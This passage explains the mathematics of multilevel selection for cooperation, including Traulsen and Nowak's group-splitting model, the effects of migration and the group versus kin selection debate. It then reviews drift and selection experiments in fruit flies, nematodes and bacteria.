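The condition also excludes the most obvious kinds of randomness in a donation game. If the benefit b varies, cooperators and defectors receive the same average benefit in a large population, so ln r hardly changes. If the cost c varies, ln r has the same variance whether cooperators are rare or common, and the noise raises ρ_C and ρ_D equally. Neither kind of noise changes which probability is higher. Cooperators need noise whose effect on ln r depends on how common they are, such as variation only in their payoff from meeting a defector.

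The condition does not contain N, but it matters mainly in small populations. In a large population, noise that favours the rarer type can keep cooperators and defectors coexisting for an extremely long time, during which cooperators make up at most half of the population in a prisoner's dilemma. Drift eventually carries the population to all-C or all-D. This is why Wang and colleagues attribute the higher fixation probability of cooperators to random payoffs and demographic noise together.

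Wang and colleagues find the same effect of shared noise under several rules of reproduction and imitation, but it disappears if individuals compare payoffs in pairs and copy according to the Fermi function. Under that rule, a good event helps cooperators exactly as much as an equally large bad event harms them, whatever the proportions of cooperators and defectors.

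## Cooperation in many small groups

In a single well-mixed population of constant size, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over stays below the neutral benchmark unless payoffs vary at random for everyone at once. If the same individuals live in many small groups that compete with one another, that chance can rise above the benchmark without this variation. Some small groups come to consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and competition between groups lets them spread.

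### What drift does in isolated groups

For example, 1,000 isolated groups of five each start with one cooperator and four defectors. They play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and fitness is exponential in payoff with selection intensity β = 0.01. Defectors are then 1.8% fitter than cooperators, and a lone cooperator takes over its group with probability 19.3%. On average, about 193 groups end up with five cooperators and the other 807 with none, so the total number of cooperators falls from 1,000 to about 965. Without selection, an average of 200 groups would end up with five cooperators.

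Drift therefore does not raise the average number of cooperators. Rare mutation makes little difference, since each isolated group would still spend less than half its time (48%) as all-C.

Drift does create differences between groups. Every group starts with 20% cooperators and ends with either 100% or none. Members of an all-C group earn 2 each and members of an all-D group earn nothing, but this has no effect as long as each group's size is fixed and its members compete only with one another.

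### Groups that split

Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, let such groups compete. A population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Each time step goes as follows:

1. One individual from the whole population reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness. Its offspring joins the parent's group.
2. If the group now has more than n members, a random member usually dies.
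3. With a small probability q, the group splits in two instead. Its members divide at random between the two new groups, and a random group from the population disappears, so that the number of groups stays at m.

Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008) point out in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity* that only individuals have payoffs and reproduce in this model. Groups with fitter members reach the size limit sooner and so split more often.

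If splitting is rare, one type takes over each group long before the group splits. The contest then has two stages, and each is a Moran process. Traulsen and Nowak work with weak selection, where their intensity w has the same effect as β.

In the first stage, a lone cooperator must take over its own group. The defectors' payoff lead is c + b/(n − 1), because a cooperator also helps its rivals, and the approximation for a small advantage gives a probability of

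(1/n) × [1 − β((n − 1)c + b)/2].

In the second stage, the all-C group must replace the m − 1 all-D groups. Its members earn b − c each, so it splits about 1 + β(b − c) times as often as an all-D group, while every group is equally likely to disappear. This advantage is constant, because a group's payoff does not depend on the other groups. The same approximation applies with groups in place of individuals, but now the advantage belongs to the cooperators:

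(1/m) × [1 + β(m − 1)(b − c)/2].

Multiplying the two and leaving out the tiny term in β² gives

ρ_C ≈ (1/nm) × [1 + (β/2) × ((m − 1)(b − c) − (n − 1)c − b)].

The population has nm members, so the neutral benchmark is 1/(nm). A cooperator's chance is above it if (m − 1)(b − c) is greater than (n − 1)c + b. Collecting the terms in b and c turns this into (m − 2)b > (n + m − 2)c, or

**b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).**

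With many groups, the threshold for b/c is close to 1 + n/m. A defector's fixation probability has the same form as a cooperator's with the signs reversed, so the same condition makes ρ_D less than 1/(nm). With two groups, the condition can never hold, because b − c cannot exceed (n − 1)c + b.

### Twenty groups of five

Suppose there are 20 groups of five, with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.01 as before. The benefit must exceed 1.28 times the cost, and it is three times the cost. The Moran formulas for exponential fitness give:

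| | Takes over its group | Its group takes over the rest | Takes over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0.193 | 0.060 | 0.0116 |
| Lone defector | 0.207 | 0.041 | 0.0085 |
| Neutral individual | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.0100 |

The cooperator's chance is 3.5% below the neutral chance in the first stage and 20% above it in the second. Overall, the cooperator is 1.36 times as likely as a defector to take over. In a well-mixed population of 100 with the same payoffs, it would be 0.36 times as likely.

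The result depends on how the 100 individuals are divided:

| Groups | Members per group | b/c must exceed | ρ_C/ρ_D for b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.04 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 20 | 7.67 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 50 | never enough | 0.61 |

Smaller groups help cooperators in both stages. Chance has more influence within a smaller group. If the total population stays the same, smaller groups also mean more groups, which gives selection between groups more time to act during a takeover.

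Types other than cooperators can also spread when they do well among their own kind. De Azevedo-Lopes and Traulsen (2026), in *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, simulated up to 120 individuals of 1,000 possible types, with random payoffs and a steady flow of immigrants. When they divided the population into two to six groups, pairs of types that each do best when common made up a larger share of interactions than in a single group, and pairs that can coexist made up a smaller share.

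### Weak and strong selection

With exponential fitness, Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak find a ratio that holds at any selection intensity. In the donation game it is

ρ_C/ρ_D = exp(β[(m − 2)(b − c) − nc]).

Whether cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors therefore does not depend on β. Whether they beat the neutral benchmark does, as the case of 20 groups of five shows:

| β | Cooperator takes over its group | All-C group takes over the rest | ρ_C | ρ_D |
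|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.193 | 0.060 | 0.0116 | 0.0085 |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.0252 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.865 | 0.0007 | about 2 in 10¹⁷ |

At β = 0.1, a single cooperator is two and a half times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral individual. At β = 1, an all-cooperator group nearly always takes over the population, but only about one cooperator in 1,300 takes over its own group. When selection is strong, Traulsen and colleagues therefore compare the fixation probabilities of cooperators and defectors with each other rather than with that of a neutral individual.

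The best case for cooperators is near-neutrality inside groups and strong selection between them. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give the two levels separate selection intensities. In their version each cooperator also receives a share of its own gift, which removes the b term from the first stage. Cooperators are then more likely to take over than defectors if the intensity between groups, divided by the intensity within them, exceeds

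(n − 1)c/[(m − 1)(b − c)].

The formula in the paper has m − 2, but this should be m − 1 because the product the formula is derived from has m − 1 factors. For 20 groups of five, the limit is 0.105, so selection between groups can be almost ten times weaker than selection within them.

Cooney and colleagues also consider infinitely many groups of infinite size. Chance cannot produce all-cooperator groups in this case, so cooperation survives only if groups with nearly all cooperators exist from the start. If every mixture of cooperators and defectors is equally common at first, the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them must also exceed c/(b − c), which is 0.5 in this example. At a relative strength of 1, the average payoff settles at half of what an all-cooperator population would earn.

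### How rare splitting and mutation must be

Assuming that groups rarely split simplifies the mathematics, but cooperation does not depend on it. In simulations by Traulsen and colleagues, more frequent splitting favours cooperators. Groups are then smaller on average, and a mixed group that splits may produce an all-cooperator group without cooperators first taking over the mixed group.

Takeover is slow when groups rarely split. A takeover of 20 groups by chance alone requires about 380 splits. If q is 0.001, that is roughly 380,000 births, or 3,800 generations in a population of 100. The formula assumes that no other mutant interferes during this time.

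*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) describes a similar problem in a model where people can imitate members of other groups. If mutation introduces new strategies faster than this imitation can spread any one of them, different groups use different strategies. The paper also finds that dividing a population has opposing effects. Small groups favour spite among their members, but people are more likely to imitate members of highly cooperative groups.

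### Migration

The model is far more sensitive to migration. Suppose that each offspring moves to a random group with probability λ. Traulsen and Nowak's condition for many large groups becomes

**b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q,**

where λ/q is the number of migrants per split. Without migration, cooperators face their disadvantage within a group only once, when the first of them takes over its own group. With migration they face it again and again, because a defector that arrives in an all-C group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator is to take over an all-D group.

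Böttcher and Nagler (2016), in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, changed one rule. When a group splits, the group that disappears is no longer a random one, and groups with lower average fitness are more likely to go. An all-C group then splits more often and also survives better, which roughly doubles its advantage. Without migration, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3). The full weak-selection formulas for 20 groups of five give these thresholds for b/c:

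| Migrants per split | Random extinction | Less fit groups die more often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 7.18 | 3.92 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators lose their advantage at about 1.5 migrants per split under random extinction, but selective extinction raises this threshold to about 3.4. Böttcher and Nagler's simulations, with β = 0.1 and q = 0.001, agreed closely with their formula.

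### Competition between neighbouring groups

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, a new group can replace any other group, but real groups may compete mostly with their neighbours. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2019) puts groups on a ring and compares two rules. Under the first, a new group replaces a neighbour of its parent group. Under the second, any group may disappear, and the groups between the parent group and the lost one shift along to make room for the new group.

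Cooperation requires a higher b/c under the local rule whenever there are more than three groups. Migrants move between neighbouring groups, so groups with many cooperators tend to have neighbours that also have many cooperators and are harder to outcompete. The increase in the required b/c can be large at intermediate migration rates, but it vanishes as migration approaches zero, the limit in which the simple condition above holds. Each group is then all-C or all-D nearly all the time, and restricting replacement to neighbouring groups does not change the fixation probabilities, just as it does not for single individuals on a ring.

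Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that local competition between groups supports cooperation. In their model, groups play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, so a cooperative group bears a cost to help them. If all groups mix freely, cooperation loses both within and between groups. On a ring, cooperative groups can benefit one another, and more cooperation evolves when neighbours compete to fill a vacant place than when selection acts across the whole ring. The model treats change inside a group of about 100 as deterministic, so drift within groups plays no part. New differences between groups come from the random way groups split.

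### Group selection or kin selection

*Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists group selection and kin selection as two of five separate mechanisms, each with its own rule. The rule for group selection is b/c > 1 + n/m. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) objected in *Group selection and kin selection* that the group selection model is an example of kin selection. Group members share more recent ancestors with one another than with the rest of the population, which is all kin selection requires.

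Lehmann and colleagues derived Traulsen and Nowak's exact condition with the methods of kin selection. During the first stage, only a helper's effect on itself matters, and selection opposes helping. By the second stage, everyone in a group descends from one ancestor, so relatedness within the group is 1, its maximum. According to Lehmann and colleagues, helping can evolve in this model because a growing group replaces other groups, so helpers do not compete for places with the relatives they help. In models where individuals compete locally, this competition can completely cancel the benefit of helping.

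In their second model, every group splits in each generation instead of only rarely, all adults die, and migrants move at random. With many groups and little migration, helping spreads if b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nλ, where b is the benefit of helping, c is its cost, n is the group size, m is the number of groups and λ is the migration rate. For 20 groups of five and 1% migration, the threshold is 1.35.

In reply, Traulsen and colleagues accept that kin-selection methods can reproduce some of their results. They argue that these methods require weak selection and give the same comparison of ρ_C and ρ_D only for games with equal gains from switching. They also hold that group selection does not require genetic relatedness. The donation game has equal gains from switching, so the two approaches make the same prediction for it under weak selection. The dispute is then about what to call the process and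 which method extends to other games.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, rejects the claim that all group selection is kin selection. Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection when the effect of cooperating does not depend on how many others cooperate. It can fail when help works only if enough people contribute.

According to *Price's equation made clear* (2020), kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing one process, and the debate over them was "largely over nothing". Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, call the two approaches complementary. Van Veelen objects to using Price's equation for this purpose because it treats every model as if it were linear.

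### Do real groups meet the conditions?

In *Simulation of group selection models* (2026), Agner Fog argues that Moran and game-theory models simplify too much in order to suit particular mathematical methods. Fog simulated a range of more detailed models, including some with selective extinction, selective migration and groups that fight over territory. In these simulations, group selection could override individual selection only under very restrictive conditions. Social insects, some parasites and a few other species meet these conditions, but Fog considers it unlikely that human ancestors did.

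Migration also mattered in the simulation of social insects. Altruism spread only in areas where a gene for keeping outsiders out of the nest was already common.

Fog's conclusion is about genetic evolution, and Fog expects culture to have played an important part in human altruism. If reproduction in Traulsen and Nowak's model means imitation, the limit on migration becomes a limit on how often people copy someone from another group, because this copying can bring defection into a cooperative group.

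## Experiments on selection and chance in small populations

Testing the fixation formulas directly would require starting many small populations with one cooperator each and many with one defector each, at several population sizes, and counting the takeovers. None of the experiments below does all of this, but geneticists have measured drift in fruit flies and the early loss of newcomers in worms, and microbiologists have followed cooperating bacteria through repeated bottlenecks.

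### Drift in bottles of sixteen flies

In 1956 Peter Buri published an experiment on a fruit-fly gene for eye colour with two versions of nearly equal fitness. *How Drift Affects Heterozygosity* (Rogers, 2024) describes the design. In the first of two series, Buri kept 107 bottles of flies for 19 generations, with eight male and eight female parents per bottle in each generation. All the founding flies carried one copy of each version, so both versions started at 50%. The 16 parents in a bottle carried 32 copies of the gene, two each, and these copies correspond to the N individuals in the formulas. Buri followed 212 lines in all, according to *popgen drift*, a computer exercise that simulates the experiment.

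As drift carries bottles towards a single version, fewer flies carry both. In the Wright-Fisher process, the expected share of such flies falls by 1/32 in each generation. It was one half after the first round of random mating, so 18 generations later it should have been

1/2 × (1 − 1/32)¹⁸ = 28%.

The actual share was about 20%. Rogers shows that the flies in the first series behaved like a Wright-Fisher population with 18 gene copies, for which the expected share is 18%, and those in the second like one with 23.

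The effective size was therefore just over half the number of gene copies in the bottle. By the formula Ne = (N − 1)/σ², an effective size of 18 means that the number of copies each gene leaves has a variance of about 1.7, compared with about 1 in the Wright-Fisher process. Some flies probably had many more surviving offspring than others, even though Buri chose the parents of each generation at random.

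The effective size affects both how many bottles reach fixation and how much selection matters. After 19 generations of the Wright-Fisher process, about half of populations with 18 gene copies have lost one of the two versions, compared with about a fifth of those with 32. If one version had a constant 1% advantage and the effective size were 32, a single copy of the other version would be about 53% as likely to reach fixation as a single copy of the favored one. With an effective size of 18, it would be about 70% as likely. An experimenter who put the actual number of gene copies into the formula would overestimate the effect of selection.

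Buri's fly experiment tests the neutral part of the theory. The two versions of the gene were almost equally fit and started out equally common, so the experiment cannot measure the fixation probability of a single copy or how much a fitness advantage changes it.

It is also hard to identify the rule of reproduction from such data. *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis* (2016) compares the Wright-Fisher process with a simpler model in which random changes follow a bell curve. The Wright-Fisher process fitted a large data set from an evolution experiment better, but the two models may be impossible to tell apart if the experiment is short, the population is large, or the samples are small or infrequent. Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of drift even when the data do not show exactly how it arises.

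### When the less fit gene wins

Warwick Kerr and Sewall Wright studied genes under selection in very small fly populations in 1954. Angus, who later ran a similar experiment, cites their conclusion that random changes in gene frequency can balance or outweigh selection. In one of their experiments, a strongly disfavoured gene sometimes took over.

The formulas show how small a population must be for this to happen. Suppose that both versions of a gene start at 50% and one has a constant advantage. Under the Wright-Fisher process, the other version takes over with a probability of about 1/(1 + r^Ne), where Ne counts gene copies:

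| Advantage of the fitter version | Ne = 9 | Ne = 16 | Ne = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 5% | 0.3% |

Eight flies carry 16 copies of a gene. If their effective size is smaller in the same proportion as in Buri's first series, it is 9 copies, and a gene with a 20% disadvantage becomes fixed about three times as often as expected with 16. An experimenter who did not know the effective size could mistake this for weaker selection.

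Genes in flies also fit the condition of constant advantage less neatly than the model's defectors do. Selection acts on the whole fly, which may carry two different versions of a gene, so the advantage of one version can depend on which version it is paired with. Mating adds another complication. Angus studied a mutation that gives flies white eyes, and altered the mating ratios of white-eyed and normal flies to find out how selection worked. An experimenter needs to know this before deciding whether a single r describes the competition between the two versions.

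### Two worms among a thousand

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, comes closer to the model. Most individuals are hermaphrodites that can fertilise themselves, so researchers can breed a line of genetically identical worms. They can also synchronise the worms' reproduction, kill the parents and start each generation with a fixed number of larvae, as in the Wright-Fisher process.

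In *An experimental test on the probability of extinction of new genetic variants*, Chelo, Nédli and colleagues (2013) used such worms to test Haldane's result that most new beneficial genes disappear. They introduced a few worms of one line into populations of another and recorded how often the newcomers died out. As the theory predicts, newcomers died out less often when more were introduced, and harmful types died out more often than beneficial ones.

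Chelo describes the method in detail in *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans*. The standard population is 1,000 worms, and the invading worms carry a gene that makes them glow green, which lets experimenters count them under a microscope. In one experiment, two invaders with a large fitness advantage entered each of 35 populations. After five generations, the invaders had disappeared from 13 of the 35 (37%).

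While invaders are rare, the number of offspring each one leaves in the Wright-Fisher process approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean r. Two invaders with no fitness advantage have a 54% chance of dying out within five generations. With a 17% advantage, the chance is 37%, the same as in the experiment.

But 35 populations are too few to estimate the advantage precisely from the extinction rate alone. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 23% to 54%, which just reaches the value for invaders with no advantage. The method therefore also uses the numbers of surviving invaders. A computer simulates the experiment ten million times for each possible value of the advantage and counts how often the simulations reproduce the observed sequences. In Chelo's tests with artificial data, 30 populations were enough for accurate estimates, but ten gave values that were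 too low when the true advantage was below 10%.

The experiment ends after five generations, long before any invader could take over. With a 17% advantage, two invaders would eventually die out in about 52% of large populations, and roughly 70% of these losses would occur within the five generations. Chelo cites a theoretical threshold of ln(2)/s individuals, or four worms for s = 0.17, above which extinction should be negligible. By the Wright-Fisher formula, however, four such worms still have more than a one in four chance of leaving no lasting descendants.

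In the 2013 experiments, invaders that reached intermediate numbers sometimes seemed to persist alongside the residents, with neither type heading for fixation. An advantage that shrinks as a type becomes common would produce this pattern. The fixation formula, which assumes a constant advantage, would then be wrong for these lines, even if the early losses fit the theory well.

The measured advantage may partly reflect the glowing gene, whose effect on fitness the experimenter cannot separate from that of the worm's other genes. It may also reflect injury, since the experimenter moves invaders by hand but residents as larvae in liquid. Chelo therefore uses counts from the third generation onwards, when any injury should matter less, and recommends a second set of experiments in which the two lines swap roles. The two sets may give different results, since a line that invades well may resist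 invasion poorly.

The starting number of invaders is harder to control in other organisms. Chelo notes that Gifford and colleagues, in an earlier experiment with a fungus, could not be certain how many invaders each population received and had to estimate the number. *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance* reports that only a few studies, in fungi, bacteria and nematodes, have followed beneficial mutations from when they were rare.

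### Four population sizes and a selfish gene

*Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large* reports an experiment on a related worm, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry their own DNA. Some of this DNA is selfish, meaning that it increases its share inside a worm without helping the worm. The experimenters kept six natural strains at population sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for up to 50 generations, with five populations for each combination of strain and size. Selfish copies initially made up between zero and 50% of the mitochondrial DNA, depending on the strain. They spread in the small populations but not in the large ones.

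This only appears to contradict the idea that small populations help cooperators, because here each worm is a group of mitochondria and the number of worms is the number of groups. Selfish DNA becomes more common within a worm, but selection between worms works against it if worms that carry a lot of it leave fewer offspring. When there is only one worm in each generation, selection between worms cannot act. In Traulsen and Nowak's multilevel model, cooperation is also harder to sustain when there are few groups.

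The experiment measured selfish DNA's share of the total, not fixation probabilities, and most strains already carried selfish DNA. Some of the smallest populations also died out, which the formulas do not include. In one strain, three of the five single-worm lines died out, after 14, 25 and 36 generations.

### Bacterial cooperators and cheats

Some bacteria cooperate by making a substance that benefits their neighbours. Brockhurst (2007), in *Population Bottlenecks Promote Cooperation in Bacterial Biofilms*, studied *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can form a mat on the surface of a liquid. Cells called wrinkly spreaders make the cellulose-like material that holds the mat together. This gives them access to oxygen but slows their growth. Some mutate into smooth cells, which weaken the mat by living in it without making the material.

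Brockhurst started six populations from each of four separate wrinkly spreader lines, 24 in total, and moved a sample of each population to a fresh tube every four days. The six treatments used samples of different sizes, from about a thousand cells to about a hundred million. After 16 days, cheats were more common in the populations that had passed through larger bottlenecks (P = 0.027).

Bottleneck size had a moderate effect, accounting for about 15% of the variation in the share of cooperators. The founding line accounted for about 34%, and the remaining half was unexplained. Total population density did not differ significantly between treatments, so crowding probably does not explain the result.

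This is probably not the drift that the fixation formulas describe. In the harshest treatment, a population grew a millionfold between transfers, which takes about 20 doublings. Its effective size, calculated from the average of 1/N over those generations, is then at least 10,000 cells. Chance outweighs selection in a population of that size only if the fitness difference is below about 0.005%, and making the mat probably slows growth by much more than that.

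Chance in which cells are sampled is a simpler possible explanation for the trend. The populations start with cooperators only, so the first defectors are rare. If one cell in a thousand is a defector, a sample of a thousand cells misses all the defectors 37% of the time, while a sample of 100,000 practically never does. Small samples therefore often reset the population to all cooperators, which makes a defector less likely to displace established cooperators. The experiment does not show how often a rare cooperator displaces established defectors, because no population started with mostly defectors.

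Brockhurst explains the result by relatedness. A population that descends from fewer founders contains closer relatives, so more of the benefit goes to other cooperators. The cheats' advantage also varies in this system, because selection tends to favour rare types when the bacteria diversify, and a mat can support cheats only while enough cooperators hold it together.

An earlier experiment that Brockhurst describes used far smaller bottlenecks. Researchers founded new patches with either one or two clones of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, drawn from a mixture of cooperators and cheats, and found more cooperation in the patches founded by one clone. Those patches contain only one type from the start. If the mixture is half cooperators, a patch with two founding clones has both types half the time, and the cheats there can exploit the cooperators. Founding by one clone therefore produces groups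 of a single type, as the first stage of the group-splitting model does, but without selection. A cooperator founds such a patch with a probability equal to cooperators' share of the mixture, whereas in the model it must first displace defectors that have a fitness advantage.

### Bottlenecks with several kinds of cooperation

A newer experiment complicates the idea that small bottlenecks favour cooperation. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) used the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells cooperate to digest food, kill prey, form spore-filled bodies when they starve, and help one another's spores germinate. The experimental lines were founded from four colonies and went through ten cycles of growth, starvation and predation, with either 1% or 15% of the cells moved on at each transfer.

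The smaller bottleneck preserved the ability to form spores and improved growth. Clones from the 1% treatment grew 3.26 times as much in 48 hours as clones from the 15% treatment. The larger bottleneck favoured predation and germination. In the two clones that Kalathera and colleagues compared, all the spores from the 15% treatment germinated within four hours, while none from the 1% treatment did. Over the whole life cycle, the 15% clones were fitter than their ancestor, but the 1% clones only matched it.

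A bottleneck can favour one form of cooperation while reducing another. Kalathera and colleagues attribute this to trade-offs between the traits, such as between making many spores and making ones that germinate quickly. A model with one type of cooperator and one type of defector cannot represent such trade-offs.

The experiment provides little evidence about drift because even the 1% sample contained about 100,000 cells. Kalathera and colleagues also doubt that drift had a strong effect. The measurements compare three clones from one population with three clones from another, so part of the difference may be specific to those two populations. However, all the 1% populations formed visibly better spore bodies than the 15% ones.

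### What a direct measurement would need

The experiments differ in which type was rare at the start and in how far the researchers followed it:

| Experiment | Population size | Replicates | Starting mixture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buri's flies, as described by Rogers | 16 flies | 107 in the first series | Two nearly equal versions at 50% each | Change over 19 generations |
| Chelo | 1,000 worms | 35 | Two fitter invaders | Losses within five generations |
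| *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large* | 1 to 1,000 worms | 30 at each size | Selfish DNA at 0–50% | Its share over up to 50 generations |
| Brockhurst | 10³ to 10⁸ cells at each transfer | 4 at each size | Cooperators only | Share of cheats after 16 days |
| Kalathera and colleagues | About 10⁵ cells or 15 times as many | Four founding colonies | One ancestral type | Traits after ten cycles |

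None of these experiments measured both ρ_C and ρ_D, and only the study of selfish DNA kept whole populations at several small sizes. None involved people copying one another, so they provide no estimate of β for imitation.

The worm method could be adapted to measure the two probabilities. Chelo's exchange of roles already supplies both halves of the test if the experimenter starts with one invader and continues until one line has disappeared. Under the Wright-Fisher process, with a constant 10% advantage, the number of populations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between ρ_C and ρ_D at the 5% level is:

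| Population size | ρ_D | ρ_C | Populations of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.452 | 430 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.132 | 110 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.037 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.174 | 0.000000001 | 40 |

The test would take a reasonable amount of time in small populations. When a single worm's descendants take over a population of ten, the takeover lasts just under 20 generations on average, or about eleven weeks at four days per generation. In a population of 100, it lasts roughly 70 generations, or nine months.

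At N = 100, defectors would take over in about seven of 40 populations and cooperators in none. This result would show that the probabilities differ, but it would not be enough to measure ρ_C, since no takeovers in 40 attempts is compatible with any value up to about 7%. An experiment can therefore check the predicted ratio of ρ_C to ρ_D only in populations small enough for cooperators to take over occasionally, such as five or ten worms.
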